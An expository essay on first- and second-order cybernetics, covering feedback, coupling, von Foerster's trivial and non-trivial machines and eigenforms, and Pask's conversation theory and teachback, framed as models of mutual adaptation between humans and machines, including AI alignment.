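# Second-order cybernetics and conversation theory as models of mutual adaptation between humans and machines

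## What cybernetics is and why mutual adaptation became its subject

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field and defined it this way in a 1948 book, taking the name from the Greek word for steersman. Scott recounts in *Second-order Cybernetics* (2004) that engineers, neurologists, psychologists, anthropologists and economists had been building similar models of different things, each in their own vocabulary. The models all contained a loop, in which some effect of what a system does comes back to it and alters what it does next.

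### Feedback and goals

A heating thermostat is a simple example of feedback. Somebody sets it to 20 degrees. If its sensor reads 17, a switch turns the boiler on. The room warms, and when the reading reaches 20, the switch turns the boiler off until the room cools and the cycle starts again. This is feedback because the heat that the device releases changes its next reading. Engineers call it negative feedback because the response works against the error. In positive feedback, the response adds to whatever set it off, as when a microphone too near its own loudspeaker produces a howl.

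A thermostat is a goal-directed system, meaning one that compares its present state with a wanted state and acts to reduce the difference. The idea goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which contrasts a clock with a target-seeking torpedo. The clock's maker had a purpose for it, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. The torpedo corrects its course using signals from the target, so the goal is part of how it works. The contrast mattered because many scientists had rejected talk of purpose, which seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. Control by error avoids this problem because the torpedo steers by its current distance off course.

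Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful when it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and conceded that this definition was vague. They took purpose in voluntary human action to be a physiological fact, but for all other behaviour they did not say who does the interpreting. Von Foerster later built a good deal on that omission.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also described how feedback can fail. A machine following a moving light may turn too sharply and overshoot. It then receives a stronger signal from the other side, swings back even further, and eventually misses the light. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. A correction in the right direction can still make things worse if it is too large or comes too late.

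### When both sides respond

The room in the thermostat example has no goal of its own. To describe loops between systems that do have goals, cyberneticians needed a general account of how two systems can be joined, and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) supplied one. Two machines are joined when the output of one sets the input of the other. Neither machine's internal workings change, only the conditions it works under. If the influence runs one way, as from a microphone to an amplifier, the first machine "dominates" the second, in Ashby's term. If the output of each machine is an input to the other, there is feedback between them. Ashby called both arrangements coupling, but here the word means only the two-way kind.

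His smallest example takes two lines of algebra. Let x and y be the states of two parts, and x′ and y′ their states one step later:

x′ = 2xy
y′ = x − y²

If x is 1, the next x is 2 when y is 1 and 6 when y is 3, so the next x depends on y. The second line makes y depend on x in turn. If the first line were x′ = 2x instead, an x of 1 would be followed by 2 whatever the value of y, so x would dominate y and there would be no loop.

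Ashby concluded from this that knowing exactly how each part behaves is not enough to know how the whole will behave, because the same parts can be coupled in different ways. Even a complete specification of a teaching machine and a complete psychology of the pupil would not be enough to predict what happens when the pupil uses the machine.

Coupling also makes it harder to say which side is in control. The thermostat controls the temperature, but one could equally say that the temperature controls the switch. This sounds odd for a room, since only the thermostat has a target state, but it makes sense when a person is on the other side. Suppose a typist practises on a machine that sets a faster pace as her errors fall. Her errors determine the machine's pace, the pace shapes her skill, and her skill changes her errors. She has a goal and so, in the limited sense proposed in 1943, does the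 machine. In mutual adaptation, each side of a coupling changes in response to the other. The changes of interest are lasting ones in how a side responds, rather than momentary ones such as a switch turning on or off.

The definition does not require the two sides to have compatible goals. A heater set to 22 degrees and a cooler set to 18 in the same room are both goal-directed systems that work correctly, and they affect each other through the air. Between 18 and 22 degrees both run at once, and the temperature ends up wherever the stronger appliance pushes it. Exchanging readings and settings would not help, because neither has any incorrect information to fix. This is a goal conflict, a situation in which the two sides' goals cannot both be fully met, however well each understands the other.

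### Wiener, Ashby, von Foerster and Pask

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War, Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, and the 1943 essay grew out of it. The field therefore began with a gunner and a pilot whose goals were directly opposed. Later work on conversation and learning kept little of that conflict.

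From 1946 to 1953, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for a series of small conferences on circular causation and feedback, chaired by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. The conferences brought scattered interests together into the field of cybernetics.

W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester. He wanted principles for restoring a sick organism to normal function, and he built a machine, the homeostat, that regained its stability by changing its own settings.

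Heinz von Foerster, who was from Vienna, became a professor at the University of Illinois in 1951. He edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, partly to improve his English, according to Scott. In 1958 he founded the university's Biological Computer Laboratory, which he directed until he retired in 1976. Ashby and Pask were both visitors there.

Gordon Pask (1928–1996) founded a small research company, System Research Ltd, in 1953 and ran it from Richmond in Surrey. His two coupled systems were a person and a machine, and he built the machines, including a light show that responded to a musician, a trainer for keyboard operators, and systems for teaching whole subjects. This work led to conversation theory, his account of how two participants reach an understanding. The theory tests understanding through teachback, in which the learner explains the topic to the teacher. Pangaro (2021),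 in *Cybernetics and the AI Crisis*, writes that the theory aims to understand rigorously what makes conversation work and to make machines that converse as people do, and that it has two parallel aims for learning.

Much of this history comes from insiders. Pangaro was president of the American Society for Cybernetics when he wrote that summary. Scott was Pask's senior research associate, and he calls his own history a personal perspective and von Foerster's laboratory "an island of sanity". The dates and institutions they give are reliable enough to use. Their view that the rest of cognitive science took a wrong turn is partisan, and their rivals in symbolic AI, whom Scott blames for depriving other approaches of funding, would give a different account.

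### Counting the observer in

In 1974 von Foerster divided cybernetics into two kinds. His talk *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1979) defines first-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observing systems. A first-order study of a thermostat describes the sensor, the switch and the room from outside. A second-order study also includes the person describing them: who chose temperature as the quantity to watch, who picked 20 degrees, and what difference that person's presence in the room makes. Ashby had come close to this idea in 1956, when he remarked that an experimenter temporarily couples himself to the system he studies.

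Von Foerster rejected the rule that a description must leave out the properties of the observer. He argued that the rule makes no sense because there would be no description without an observer able to describe. But a physicist can accept that someone had to read the dial and still hold that the reading doesn't depend on who read it. The argument is stronger when the thing observed reacts to being watched. A pupil reacts to a teacher, so a teacher who leaves herself out of her account of the pupil leaves out one of the causes of the pupil's behavior.

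Von Foerster credited Pask with having drawn a similar distinction based on purpose. The observer stipulates the system's purpose in a first-order analysis and his own purpose in a second-order one. Von Foerster warned that if we do not stipulate our own purpose, "somebody else will determine a purpose for us."

This is also how mutual adaptation became central to cybernetics. Von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, recalled that researchers who took up circularity began to see themselves as parts of larger circles, in a family, a society or a culture. He contrasted an independent observer, who watches the world go by, with a participant in its give and take. For von Foerster, a participant changes the system and is changed by it, so once the cybernetician is inside the loop, a description of adaptation on only one side is incomplete. Pask had already reached much the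 same view by building machines that changed their behaviour to suit people who were changing theirs.

### Alignment, and two questions

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and stay within the limits that people intend. In the usual view, only the machine has to change, because people judge its behaviour and developers correct it. Bidirectional alignment is the view that alignment also includes people adapting to AI. On this view, a student who learns when to doubt an AI tutor contributes to alignment, as do the developers who train the tutor to stop handing out answers.

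How much of this did Ashby, von Foerster and Pask anticipate, and what did they leave out about cases where the two sides have different goals?

The second question needs asking because some of the best-known statements of second-order cybernetics assume that the parties' interests agree. Scott reports von Foerster's maxim that "A is better off when B is better off", and likens it to the commandment to love one's neighbour. The maxim is good advice, and it is true of a pupil and a decent teacher, but not of the gunner and the pilot. Cyberneticians did not ignore conflict entirely, since Ashby gave a few pages of his book to games and strategies. It is less clear whether anything in Pask's work deals with conflict in conversation.

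### What kinds of evidence there are

Formal theory applies most widely. Ashby studied "all possible machines", including those nobody has built, and defended this by pointing out that physicists make great use of massless springs, which do not exist. A result about coupled systems holds for every pair that meets its assumptions, but the theory cannot show whether a particular pupil and machine meet them.

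A demonstration machine, such as Ashby's homeostat or Pask's light show, proves that a device can produce the behaviour in question, but not that brains or conversations work the same way. An exhibit also has no control group for comparison. Pask's keyboard trainer had to meet a harder standard because he meant to sell it, and buyers would want it to produce competent operators. Even so, commercial success could be partly due to price or novelty, and faster learning would not show which feature of the machine was responsible.

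Laboratory studies can answer that last question if the experimenter assigns people to different conditions and keeps everything else the same. Their drawbacks are that the tasks are short and the groups small, and that Pask's own team ran the studies of his ideas. Classroom trials follow ordinary students over weeks of lessons and can show whether a method raises results in use, but seldom why. They also tend to measure only the student, so a trial can find a large gain without any evidence that the tutor adapted to anyone.

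Experiments with current AI systems can do better there, because researchers can record every exchange and examine the model as well as the person. They can also assign the two sides different goals, so these experiments are the most likely source of direct evidence about goal conflict. But a goal assigned briefly in an experiment is a poor substitute for one that somebody actually holds, and companies replace their models so quickly that a finding about one may not apply to the next.

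The last kind of evidence comes from comparing a passage of Pask with a recent paper on alignment and looking for the same idea in both. A close match shows that the idea was in print earlier, but not that the later writers took it from Pask or that either source was right. Scott, who is highly sympathetic to cybernetics, warns that shared models and metaphors still have to pass tests of logic and usefulness. Ashby expected cybernetics to reveal many parallels between machine, brain and society, but he thought a parallel with one field could only suggest ideas about another, never prove them.

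## Von Foerster's theory of the observer as part of the system

Anyone describing a system must first decide where it ends. That decision was the subject of a 1959 talk by von Foerster, reprinted in his essay collection *Understanding Understanding* (2003). He told a conference on self-organizing systems that such systems do not exist.

Von Foerster's argument used entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated region never falls, so if a system becomes more orderly, its surroundings must become more disorderly by at least as much. If the observer draws the boundary around both, the whole becomes less organized. If the observer seals the system off, it has no outside energy and also becomes less organized. When a refrigerator runs, the cabinet gets colder and the kitchen gets warmer, so whether "the system" is cooling depends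 on which one the speaker means. Von Foerster kept using the term "self-organizing," on the condition that the speaker includes an environment that supplies energy and order.

The observer's choice of boundary determines the question but not the answer. Two people who both draw the boundary around the kitchen will find the same rise in temperature.

Von Foerster argued that order and disorder are our inventions. He measured order by the shortness of a description and pointed out that the length of a description depends on the language. For example, the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2 seems random next to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 until one spells out the digits in English and sees that they are in alphabetical order. His conclusion goes too far. In the mathematics of description length, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest description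 by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the sequence. That amount can matter a great deal for nine digits, but it hardly matters for a billion.

Observers also assign purposes to systems. In the interview that accompanies his 1991 talk, von Foerster gave the example of tying shoelaces. People do it a little differently each time, and no physicist could calculate the movements from the starting position of the laces, but anyone can predict that the laces will end up tied. Saying "she is tying her shoes" saves the observer from describing the movements. It is also an interpretation, since she might be stalling. Pask called the purpose that an observer assigns to a system "purpose for", and the goal that the system itself holds "purpose in".

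Von Foerster pointed out that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a theory of the brain that claims to be complete must also account for the observer's act of writing it. Likewise, a teacher's account of her pupils must include her own act of describing them if it claims to be complete.

Including the observer in a description seems to require an account of the observer, then an account of whoever wrote that account, and so on without end. When an interviewer asked about a third-order cybernetics, von Foerster replied that she could go on to one but that it would create nothing new, because second-order concepts already apply to themselves. His reply addresses the endless series of theories, but no one can write a description that includes every detail of its own writing. Observers can meet a more modest requirement. For example, a teacher who studies her own pupils can report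 what she chose to measure, why, and how the measuring affected them.

### Trivial and non-trivial machines

How much could such an observer find out about the thing she is questioning? Von Foerster approached the problem through two kinds of abstract machine. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine has an internal state that can change as it works, so its output also depends on its past. Let x be the input, y the output, z the present internal state and z′ the next one:

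y = f(x, z)
z′ = g(x, z)

If the internal state z never changes, the machine is trivial, because the output y then depends only on the input x. Both kinds of machine are deterministic. A lamp with a single push button is non-trivial, since the same press turns it on or off depending on whether it was already lit. The lamp is easy to understand because its internal state is visible, but it would be harder if the bulb were in another room.

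The smallest machines are easy to count. With one binary input and one binary output, there are four trivial machines: one always gives 0, one always gives 1, one copies the input and one reverses it. Now add one binary internal state. There are four situations, because the input can be 0 or 1 and the state can be 0 or 1. In each situation the rules must fix an output and a next state, which makes four possibilities. The number of machines is therefore 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256. (The figure 256 also appears in von Foerster's own table, but there it counts only the output rules of a machine with four internal states.)

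The numbers rise steeply with more binary inputs, even if the machine still has one binary output and only two internal states:

| Binary inputs | Trivial machines | Machines with two internal states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 256 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 256 | about 4.3 billion |
| 4 | 65,536 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Some of these machines differ only in their state labels, so the number of distinct behaviours is smaller, but it grows in the same way.

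To identify a trivial machine, an observer tries each input once and writes down the result. This fails with a non-trivial machine, because trying an input may change the state. Von Foerster told a story about a box that Ashby built, with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. Ashby asked his graduate students to work out its rules, and they were still trying at six the next morning. He then told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. That figure does not fit the description, because four inputs and four states make 16 situations, each with 16 possible outcomes, which gives 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, the same as the last figure in the table. Checking them all at a million a second would still take more than half a million years.

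But nobody has to go through the list one machine at a time, because each answer can rule out many candidates. If every answer from a box with four outputs cut the candidates to a quarter, 32 answers would be enough. The size of the list is therefore weaker evidence than von Foerster thought.

Irreversible changes are a more serious obstacle. A machine might answer normally until somebody enters a certain input, then always answer 0. An observer who arrives later can never find out how it used to behave. Observers also seldom know how many internal states a machine has. One with 1,001 states can give the same answer a thousand times and a different one the next time. No finite series of tests can rule this out, because some more complicated machine will always fit the record and then do something unexpected. Von Foerster's everyday example was a car that starts every morning until the tank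 is empty.

### When each side is a black box to the other

Von Foerster coupled two non-trivial machines, meaning machines whose outputs depend on their internal states as well as their inputs. The pair receives no outside input, so its combined state at each moment determines its next one. Because the number of combined states is finite, one must eventually recur, and from then on the pair repeats the same cycle.

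Von Foerster illustrated this with an imaginary animal in a Y-shaped maze. The maze is a trivial machine because a left turn always brings a shock and a right turn always brings food. The animal has eight internal states, and it turns left in states 1 to 4 and right in states 5 to 8. A shock moves it to the next state, with state 8 leading back to state 1, while food leaves its state unchanged. An animal that begins in state 1 receives four shocks and turns right from then on. One that begins in state 8 turns right from the start. Either way, it ends up as a trivial machine. An experimenter would say that the animal had learned, and von Foerster wondered what she thinks she is measuring.

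The example is a calculation, so it is not evidence about real animals, but it shows how much a settled habit can hide. Animals in states 5, 6, 7 and 8 behave identically while the food is on the right. If the experimenter swaps the food and the shock, the animal in state 8 changes direction after one shock, while the animal in state 5 needs four. Von Foerster mistakenly argued in the same essay that internal states beyond a certain number must be redundant, because they would have to share their output rules with other states. States 5 to 8 share an output rule, yet an outsider can tell them apart by changing the maze.

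A person and an adaptive program can each change the other's behaviour while observing it. A chatbot whose reply depends on the earlier conversation is non-trivial, even if its developers change nothing between messages. Each question a person asks may alter later replies, so she cannot simply repeat a test from the same starting point. The program's actions can likewise affect its data about her. If a tutoring program offers a hint at every pause and records that the pupil takes it, the record does not show whether the pupil needed the hint or has learned to wait for it.

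Even so, the two can settle into a routine that makes each predictable to the other. Predicting a partner within a routine takes much less knowledge than identifying the partner's rules. But the prediction may fail as soon as something outside the routine changes, as it did when the food moved.

### Eigenforms

Von Foerster had a general theory of such settled results. An operation applied to a starting value, and then repeatedly to its own results, may reach a value that it reproduces unchanged. He called that value an eigenvalue, or an eigenbehaviour where the stable result is a way of acting. "Eigen" is German for "own". Later writers often call these results eigenforms.

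Von Foerster's simplest example uses a calculator with a square-root key. Starting from 16, repeated presses give 4, 2, 1.414, 1.189 and 1.091. Starting from 0.1, they give 0.316, 0.562, 0.750, 0.866 and 0.931. Both sequences approach 1, as does the sequence from any other positive number. After n presses, the result is the starting number raised to the power 1/2ⁿ. That power shrinks towards zero, and any positive number raised to the power zero is 1. The number 0 also reproduces itself, but it is unstable. Starting even slightly above it, at 0.0001, gives 0.01, 0.1, 0.316 and so on towards 1.

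In a paper for the eightieth birthday of the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, von Foerster applied his theory of the observer to perception. A creature's movements change what it senses, and what it senses guides its next movement. He proposed that an object is, for the creature, a stable result of this loop. On this view, a baby knows what a ball is when its reaching, holding and looking have settled into a reliable pattern.

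He then extended the idea to two people whose stable behaviours bring about each other, and referred to a numerical example. It takes the cosine of a number, in radians, and raises e (about 2.718) to that power. Repeating this from almost any starting number eventually gives results that alternate between about 2.445 and 0.464. If two participants take turns at this, one always ends up giving 2.445 and the other 0.464, so their relationship is stable although their numbers differ.

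Von Foerster pointed out that one cannot work backwards from a stable result to the operation behind it. Repeatedly taking the fourth root or the tenth root of a positive number leads to 1 in both cases, so someone who sees only the 1 cannot tell which root was taken. The same caution applies when people and machines adapt to each other. Suppose a warehouse manager expects a delivery to take 10 days and a forecasting program gives 6, and each then moves halfway towards the other. Both arrive at 8 and stay there. Their agreement would be just as stable if deliveries really took 14 days, because neither estimate is adjusted to actual delivery times.

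Stability also does not show that a habit benefits anyone. A pupil can spend all year pasting her homework questions into a program that returns finished answers, and she may learn nothing. To find out whether a habit helps, somebody has to compare the forecasts with the delivery dates, or test the pupil without the program.

### The ethical imperative

In a 1971 talk, von Foerster complained that schools turn children into trivial machines. If an examiner asks when Napoleon was born, "1769" is marked right, but "Seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is marked wrong, although it is the same year. He wanted schools to teach children to ask questions to which nobody yet knows the answer. He didn't object to toasters or cars being trivial machines. Predictability can be useful in people too, such as when a nurse reads back a dose. But von Foerster thought it dangerous for people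 to trivialize themselves, and Koering (2023), in *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, extends this warning to people living with AI.

A person who has become trivial has one response to each situation. Von Foerster's ethical imperative, from a 1973 talk, calls for the opposite: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." In a later talk he reworded it to begin "I shall act". The new wording fits a distinction he drew in 1991 between moral codes, in which people tell others what to do, and ethics, in which they tell themselves. An observer who believes she stands outside the world can tell the people in it what to do, but according to von Foerster, a participant can speak only for herself.

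Von Foerster asked observers to state their own purposes and take responsibility for their observations. He complained that journal editors change "I observed that" into "It can be observed that", and remarked that "it" can neither observe nor be responsible. He saw the same evasion in people who say they were only obeying orders. Suppose a consultant reports that the purpose of a tutoring program is to raise marks. She has assigned that purpose to the program, while her own may be to help a school cut its teaching budget. If she says so, readers can see why she measured marks and costs but did not check whether pupils still asked questions. She may lie about her purpose or not fully know it, and even an honest statement would not settle a disagreement between the teachers and the school about the budget.

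### Relativism and the missing procedure

If observers choose the boundaries, the vocabulary and the purposes, it is unclear why any description should be better than another. The neuroscientist Karl Pribram raised a version of this problem after one of von Foerster's talks. He said he agreed with the talk, but asked why things in his laboratory surprised him when he knew how they were supposed to go. Von Foerster answered that Pribram was inventive enough to invent even his surprises, and that he could see something new because he had stopped looking for explanations.

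This answer is poor because it may explain why Pribram noticed the result, but not why the experiment came out that way. Von Foerster's own mathematics suggests a better one. A person chooses to keep pressing the square-root key, but she does not choose that the numbers approach 1. An experimenter likewise chooses the question and the instrument, and the result can still contradict her expectations. On this reading, descriptions depend on observers without being arbitrary, but von Foerster's 1973 claim that we invent the environment we perceive can no longer be taken literally.

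He also had a reply to solipsism, the view that only oneself is real and everything else is imagined. He pictured a man in a bowler hat who believes this, but whose imaginary world contains other people much like himself. Each of them could make the same claim, and the claims cannot all be true. Von Foerster rejected solipsism on the principle that one should drop a hypothesis if it holds for each of two cases separately but not for both together. He admitted that logic does not compel anyone to accept this principle, and that someone who rejects it remains the centre of her own universe. For those who accept it, he wrote, reality is community. But a community can share a mistake, as the manager and the program did.

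Scott divides writers on cognition into realists, who think that knowledge represents an independent world, and constructivists, who think that knowers build knowledge through their own activity. He concedes that this division is something of a caricature. Many realists could accept the milder reading of von Foerster, in which observers choose the questions and the world constrains the answers.

The dispute over von Foerster's relativism is sharper when it concerns what he called undecidable questions. Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2 is decidable, because the rules of arithmetic already fix the answer. He argued that we can decide only the questions that no such framework settles, and that we are responsible for how we decide them. This makes sense for a question such as whether to regard oneself as a spectator or as a participant. But he also counted the origin of the universe as undecidable,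 because nobody was there to watch it and people give many different answers. Detectives solve crimes that nobody watched, and people can disagree even when the evidence favours one answer. If people are free to choose the answers to factual questions like this one, the charge of relativism is fair.

A separate criticism is that the ethical imperative lacks a procedure for applying it. A new brand of toothpaste and the right to vote each add a choice, but counting choices does not show which matters more. It is also unclear whose choices count. Allowing a landlord to raise the rent gives him more options but may leave his tenant with fewer. Von Foerster's reworded version refers to the "total number" of choices, but he did not explain how to add up the choices of different people.

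Von Foerster would have thought it a mistake to ask for a procedure. He agreed with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that "ethics cannot be articulated", and wanted it to be implicit in how people speak and act. He also worried that institutions let their members pass responsibility to somebody else, and a rulebook could do the same. This is a reasonable reply for one person examining her own conduct, but it does not help the landlord and the tenant, who can both sincerely claim to be increasing the number of choices. Nor is it much use to a programmer, who has to write some rule into the machine. If her tutoring program refuses to give a pupil the answer, it takes away a choice today and may give her more choices next year, and the imperative does not settle which should count.

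## Pask's conversation theory and the teachback test

Von Foerster gave no procedure for deciding whose choices should count. Pask worked out a procedure for answering a narrower question, whether two participants mean the same thing by a topic. His main statement of the theory is *Conversation, Cognition and Learning* (Pask, 1975), and *Conversation Theory* (Pask, 1976) applies it to education. The theory's central claim is that people show they understand something by rebuilding it, which someone else can observe.

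### Concepts and memories

For Pask, a topic is a relation that people can discuss, such as the one between a circle and its centre. A concept is a procedure that produces or reproduces that relation. Somebody who has the concept of a circle can make one, perhaps with a compass or with a pin and string. Pask did not count a stored description as a concept, so being able to recite "all the points at a fixed distance from a centre" is not enough.

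Pask took his vocabulary from computing, where a program is a list of instructions and compiling it puts it into a form that a particular processor can run. He defined a concept as a program that a brain, or some other suitable processor, has compiled in a stable form. A memory is a second procedure that keeps the concept stable by rebuilding it. For example, a girl who forgets the formula for the area of a triangle can recover it if she knows that two copies of a triangle fit together into a parallelogram, while a boy who learned the formula by rote cannot. In Pask's sense, her memory of the formula is this ability to rebuild it.

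Nobody can see these procedures inside a head. Pask's solution was to have two participants share the work, so that the steps pass between them as talk or action. He matched each inner process to something that an observer can record:

| Inside the participant | In talk | In action |
|---|---|---|
| Running a concept | Giving an example | Carrying out the procedure |
| Listing the steps of a concept | Explaining the topic | Building a model of it |
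| Rebuilding a concept from others | Deriving the topic | Working through the topics in a chosen order |

Pask assigned explanation and derivation to two levels of talk, L⁰ and L¹. At the lower level, L⁰, participants explain how to do a topic. At L¹, they discuss why it holds by showing how it follows from other topics. In a conversation about drawing a circle with a compass, "Put the point here and swing the pencil round" belongs to L⁰, while "The curve comes out round because the compass keeps the pencil at one distance from the point" belongs to L¹.

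### The entailment mesh

Upper-level talk needs a record of which topics follow from which. Pask drew this record as a network, the entailment mesh, in which each topic is a node with lines running to it from the topics that yield it. A learner can go on to a topic once she understands the ones it depends on, and she may choose her own route. Each node also carries instructions for building a model of its topic, so the mesh supports both levels of talk.

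Pask wanted a learner to be able to rebuild every topic in a mesh from the others, so a one-way chain of derivations was not enough. Manning's preprint *Paskian Algebra; a discursive approach to conversational multi-agent systems* gives the example of deriving Malta from "sea" and "island", which cannot support a concept because the other topics cannot be recovered in turn. Pangaro's *Questions for conversation theory or conversation theory in one hour* (2017) uses the topics of circle, compass and plane. Somebody with a compass and a plane can produce a circle, and somebody who knows about circles and planes can work out what a compass has to do. If a learner loses one topic, the others help her restore it.

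Topics can support one another and still be wrong. An astrologer can derive a person's character from his birth date and his birth date from his character, and every step will fit the system. Pask's theory is open to this danger because he drew on the coherence theory of truth, which judges a statement by how well it fits with others. In his teaching systems, an expert in the subject supplied the mesh, so a learner who matched it had only matched the expert. He also required learners to build models that run, which catches some errors, but only about things the builder put into the model.

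### P-individuals and m-individuals

An observer can count the participants in a conversation as either m-individuals or p-individuals, in Pask's terms. M-individuals ("m" for mechanical) are the brains or machines that can run the procedures. P-individuals ("p" for psychological) are coherent systems of concepts, in which concepts and memories sustain one another.

Every p-individual needs an m-individual to run it, much as a program needs a computer, but the two need not match one to one. A woman arguing with herself about whether to take a job is running two p-individuals in one brain. A surgical team that has worked together for years may be one p-individual spread over several brains. Pask also treated a whole conversation as a p-individual, which he thought let him avoid pointless questions about which brain a shared idea belongs to. The observer decides where to draw the boundary of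 a p-individual, as with von Foerster's refrigerator.

The distinction allows for machines because the definition of a p-individual does not mention brains. Pask wrote that the processor might be a brain, a collection of brains or a person and a machine together. On this view, a computer that runs a coherent system of concepts, and can explain and derive topics, takes part in a conversation on the same terms as a person. Pangaro reproduces a 1976 diagram in which Pask gave a human designer and a computer the same structure. The computer learns from the conversation, develops goals and exchanges them with the designer. The machine was a proposal, and Pangaro concedes that nobody could have built it from Pask's article alone.

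The machines Pask built were more modest. His teaching system CASTE (Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment) compared a student's models with the expert's, offered demonstrations and recorded which topics the student had understood. Its mesh stayed fixed during the conversation, so the student's concepts changed but the system's treatment of the subject could not. In a later system, THOUGHTSTICKER, subject experts could enlarge the mesh as they worked.

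Scott's *On Messages* (2017) would reserve the word "conversation" for exchanges in which the people or machines receiving messages construct meanings from them. By that standard, a computer that only checks a student's model against a stored one is not conversing. Pask's theory allows a machine to participate, but whether a particular machine qualifies depends on what it does with the messages it receives.

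### Agreement and understanding

For Pask, two participants agree on a topic when their procedures for it give the same result. They understand it together when they also agree on how and why it follows from other topics. A teacher who marks only answers therefore checks for agreement but not understanding.

Two people can give the same answers while using different procedures. Suppose a boy thinks that squaring a number means doubling it. If his teacher asks for the squares of 0 and 2, he correctly answers 0 and 4. Doubling and squaring give the same result only for those two numbers, so asking for the square of 3 would reveal his mistake. But the teacher doesn't know what mistake he is making, so she doesn't know that asking about 3 would be a better test than asking about 2.

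People can follow the same procedure without the same understanding of why it works. Two carpenters check that the corner of a frame is square by measuring 3 feet along one side and 4 feet along the other, then adjusting the frame until the diagonal is 5 feet. One knows that this works because 3² + 4² = 5², so on a bigger frame she uses 6, 8 and 10. The other copied the method from his foreman, and on a bigger frame he might try 4, 5 and 6, which gives a corner that isn't square.

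Two participants can share an understanding of a topic even if they derive it differently. Pangaro describes a participant A who derives a topic from two other topics, and a participant B who derives it from a different pair. They reach what Pask called an agreement over an understanding when each can rebuild the topic in the other's way as well as their own. Pangaro marks the version they share with an asterisk, because each still has experiences of the topic that the other lacks.

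Pask also kept track of what participants think about each other. He wrote A(P) for A's view of a problem P, and A(B(P)) for what A takes B's view to be. Two colleagues can agree about a problem while each believes that the other disagrees, so comparing A(P) with B(P) misses something that affects how they behave. Pask doubted that an exchange without any guesses about each other's views should count as a conversation.

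Pangaro adds the condition that an exchange of messages becomes a conversation only if something changes for at least one participant, such as what they understand or intend. This is a weaker requirement than mutual adaptation, because a pupil who learns from an unchanging teacher has had a conversation by Pangaro's definition.

### The strict conversation

Pask knew the drawbacks of using conversation as a scientific method. Talking about learning interrupts it, an experimenter who joins in influences the learner, and ordinary language is ambiguous. But he argued that experimenters who isolate their subjects and restrict them to simple responses learn almost nothing about conscious thought. He therefore designed a controlled form of conversation, which he called a strict conversation.

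The participants agree in advance on a limited set of topics and attend to one at a time. A topic counts as learned only when the learner has explained and derived it. Pask also split the experimenter's job between a participating agent, either a person or a machine, that talks with the learner according to fixed instructions, and an observer who gives the agent those instructions and records what happens.

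The participants also need something outside their heads to talk about. Pask called it a modelling facility, meaning equipment in which they can build and run working models. He found precedents in the Soviet "paired experiment", in which an experimenter and a subject worked on a puzzle or gadget together. The experimenter set some problems that the subject could not solve, so that the subject would have to ask for help, which would expose the reasoning. Pask also cited the Soviet psychologist Lev Landa, who concluded that teachers can only teach logic as it applies to something, such as the grammar of a sentence.

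Finally, the learner agrees to make her thinking visible by explaining what she is doing and building models that others can inspect. Pask called this the cooperative externalisation technique. He admitted that he could not remove the effect of this agreement on the results, though he thought it no worse than in an ordinary experiment. For research on teaching, that is probably fair, since most pupils who volunteer do want to be understood. The technique would tell an observer much less about a participant with something to hide, and it leaves open whether understanding would settle a conflict over goals.

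Pask had two ways of running a strict conversation. In teachback, a human experimenter talks with the learner in what Pask called slightly stilted English, and the learner explains each topic and its derivation back to the experimenter. Part of the subject matter stays in the experimenter's head, where the observer cannot inspect it, and people find it hard to follow exact instructions through a long subject. The second method, CASTE, solved both problems by replacing the experimenter with a computer and most of the talk with model-building. Pask accepted that the resulting conversation could be even more stilted.

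### A teachback about a thermostat

Here is an invented example. Joan, a heating engineer, is teaching two apprentices why the temperature in a room with a thermostat keeps going up and down. Her mesh has four topics:

- **Switching.** The boiler comes on below 20 degrees and goes off at 20.
- **Lag.** The radiators stay hot for some time after the boiler goes off, and take just as long to warm up after it comes on.
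- **Overshoot.** The temperature carries on past 20 after the boiler has switched.
- **Oscillation.** The temperature keeps rising above 20 and falling below it.

Overshoot follows from switching and lag. Oscillation follows from switching and overshoot, because after each overshoot the temperature comes back through 20 and the boiler switches again. Joan can also derive lag from switching and overshoot, because if the boiler went off at 20 and the room still got warmer, some of the heat must have arrived late.

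Her modelling facility is a simple computer model of a room in winter. The room gains a tenth of a degree a minute while the radiators are hot and loses a tenth of a degree a minute while they are cold. The lag is 10 minutes. When the room reaches 20 degrees, the boiler goes off, but the radiators heat the room for another 10 minutes and take it to 21. It then cools to 20, the boiler comes on, and the room goes on cooling for 10 minutes, to 19. A full swing takes 40 minutes. In general:

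highest temperature = 20 + heating rate × lag
lowest temperature = 20 − cooling rate × lag

Joan explains all of this to Martin, the first apprentice, and asks him to teach it back. He builds his own model, in which the temperature swings between 19 and 21. Joan asks what would happen with a lag of 5 minutes, and he correctly says the temperature would swing between 19.5 and 20.5. Joan and Martin now agree, and he would probably pass a written quiz.

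Joan then asks Martin why the temperature swings. He says that the boiler is too powerful, and that a weaker one would hold the room at 20. She tells him to halve the heating rate in his model. The room now swings between 19 and 20.5, so the peak is lower but the swing remains. Martin had noticed that every 10 minutes of lag adds a degree in each direction, and had been applying this rule correctly without knowing why it worked.

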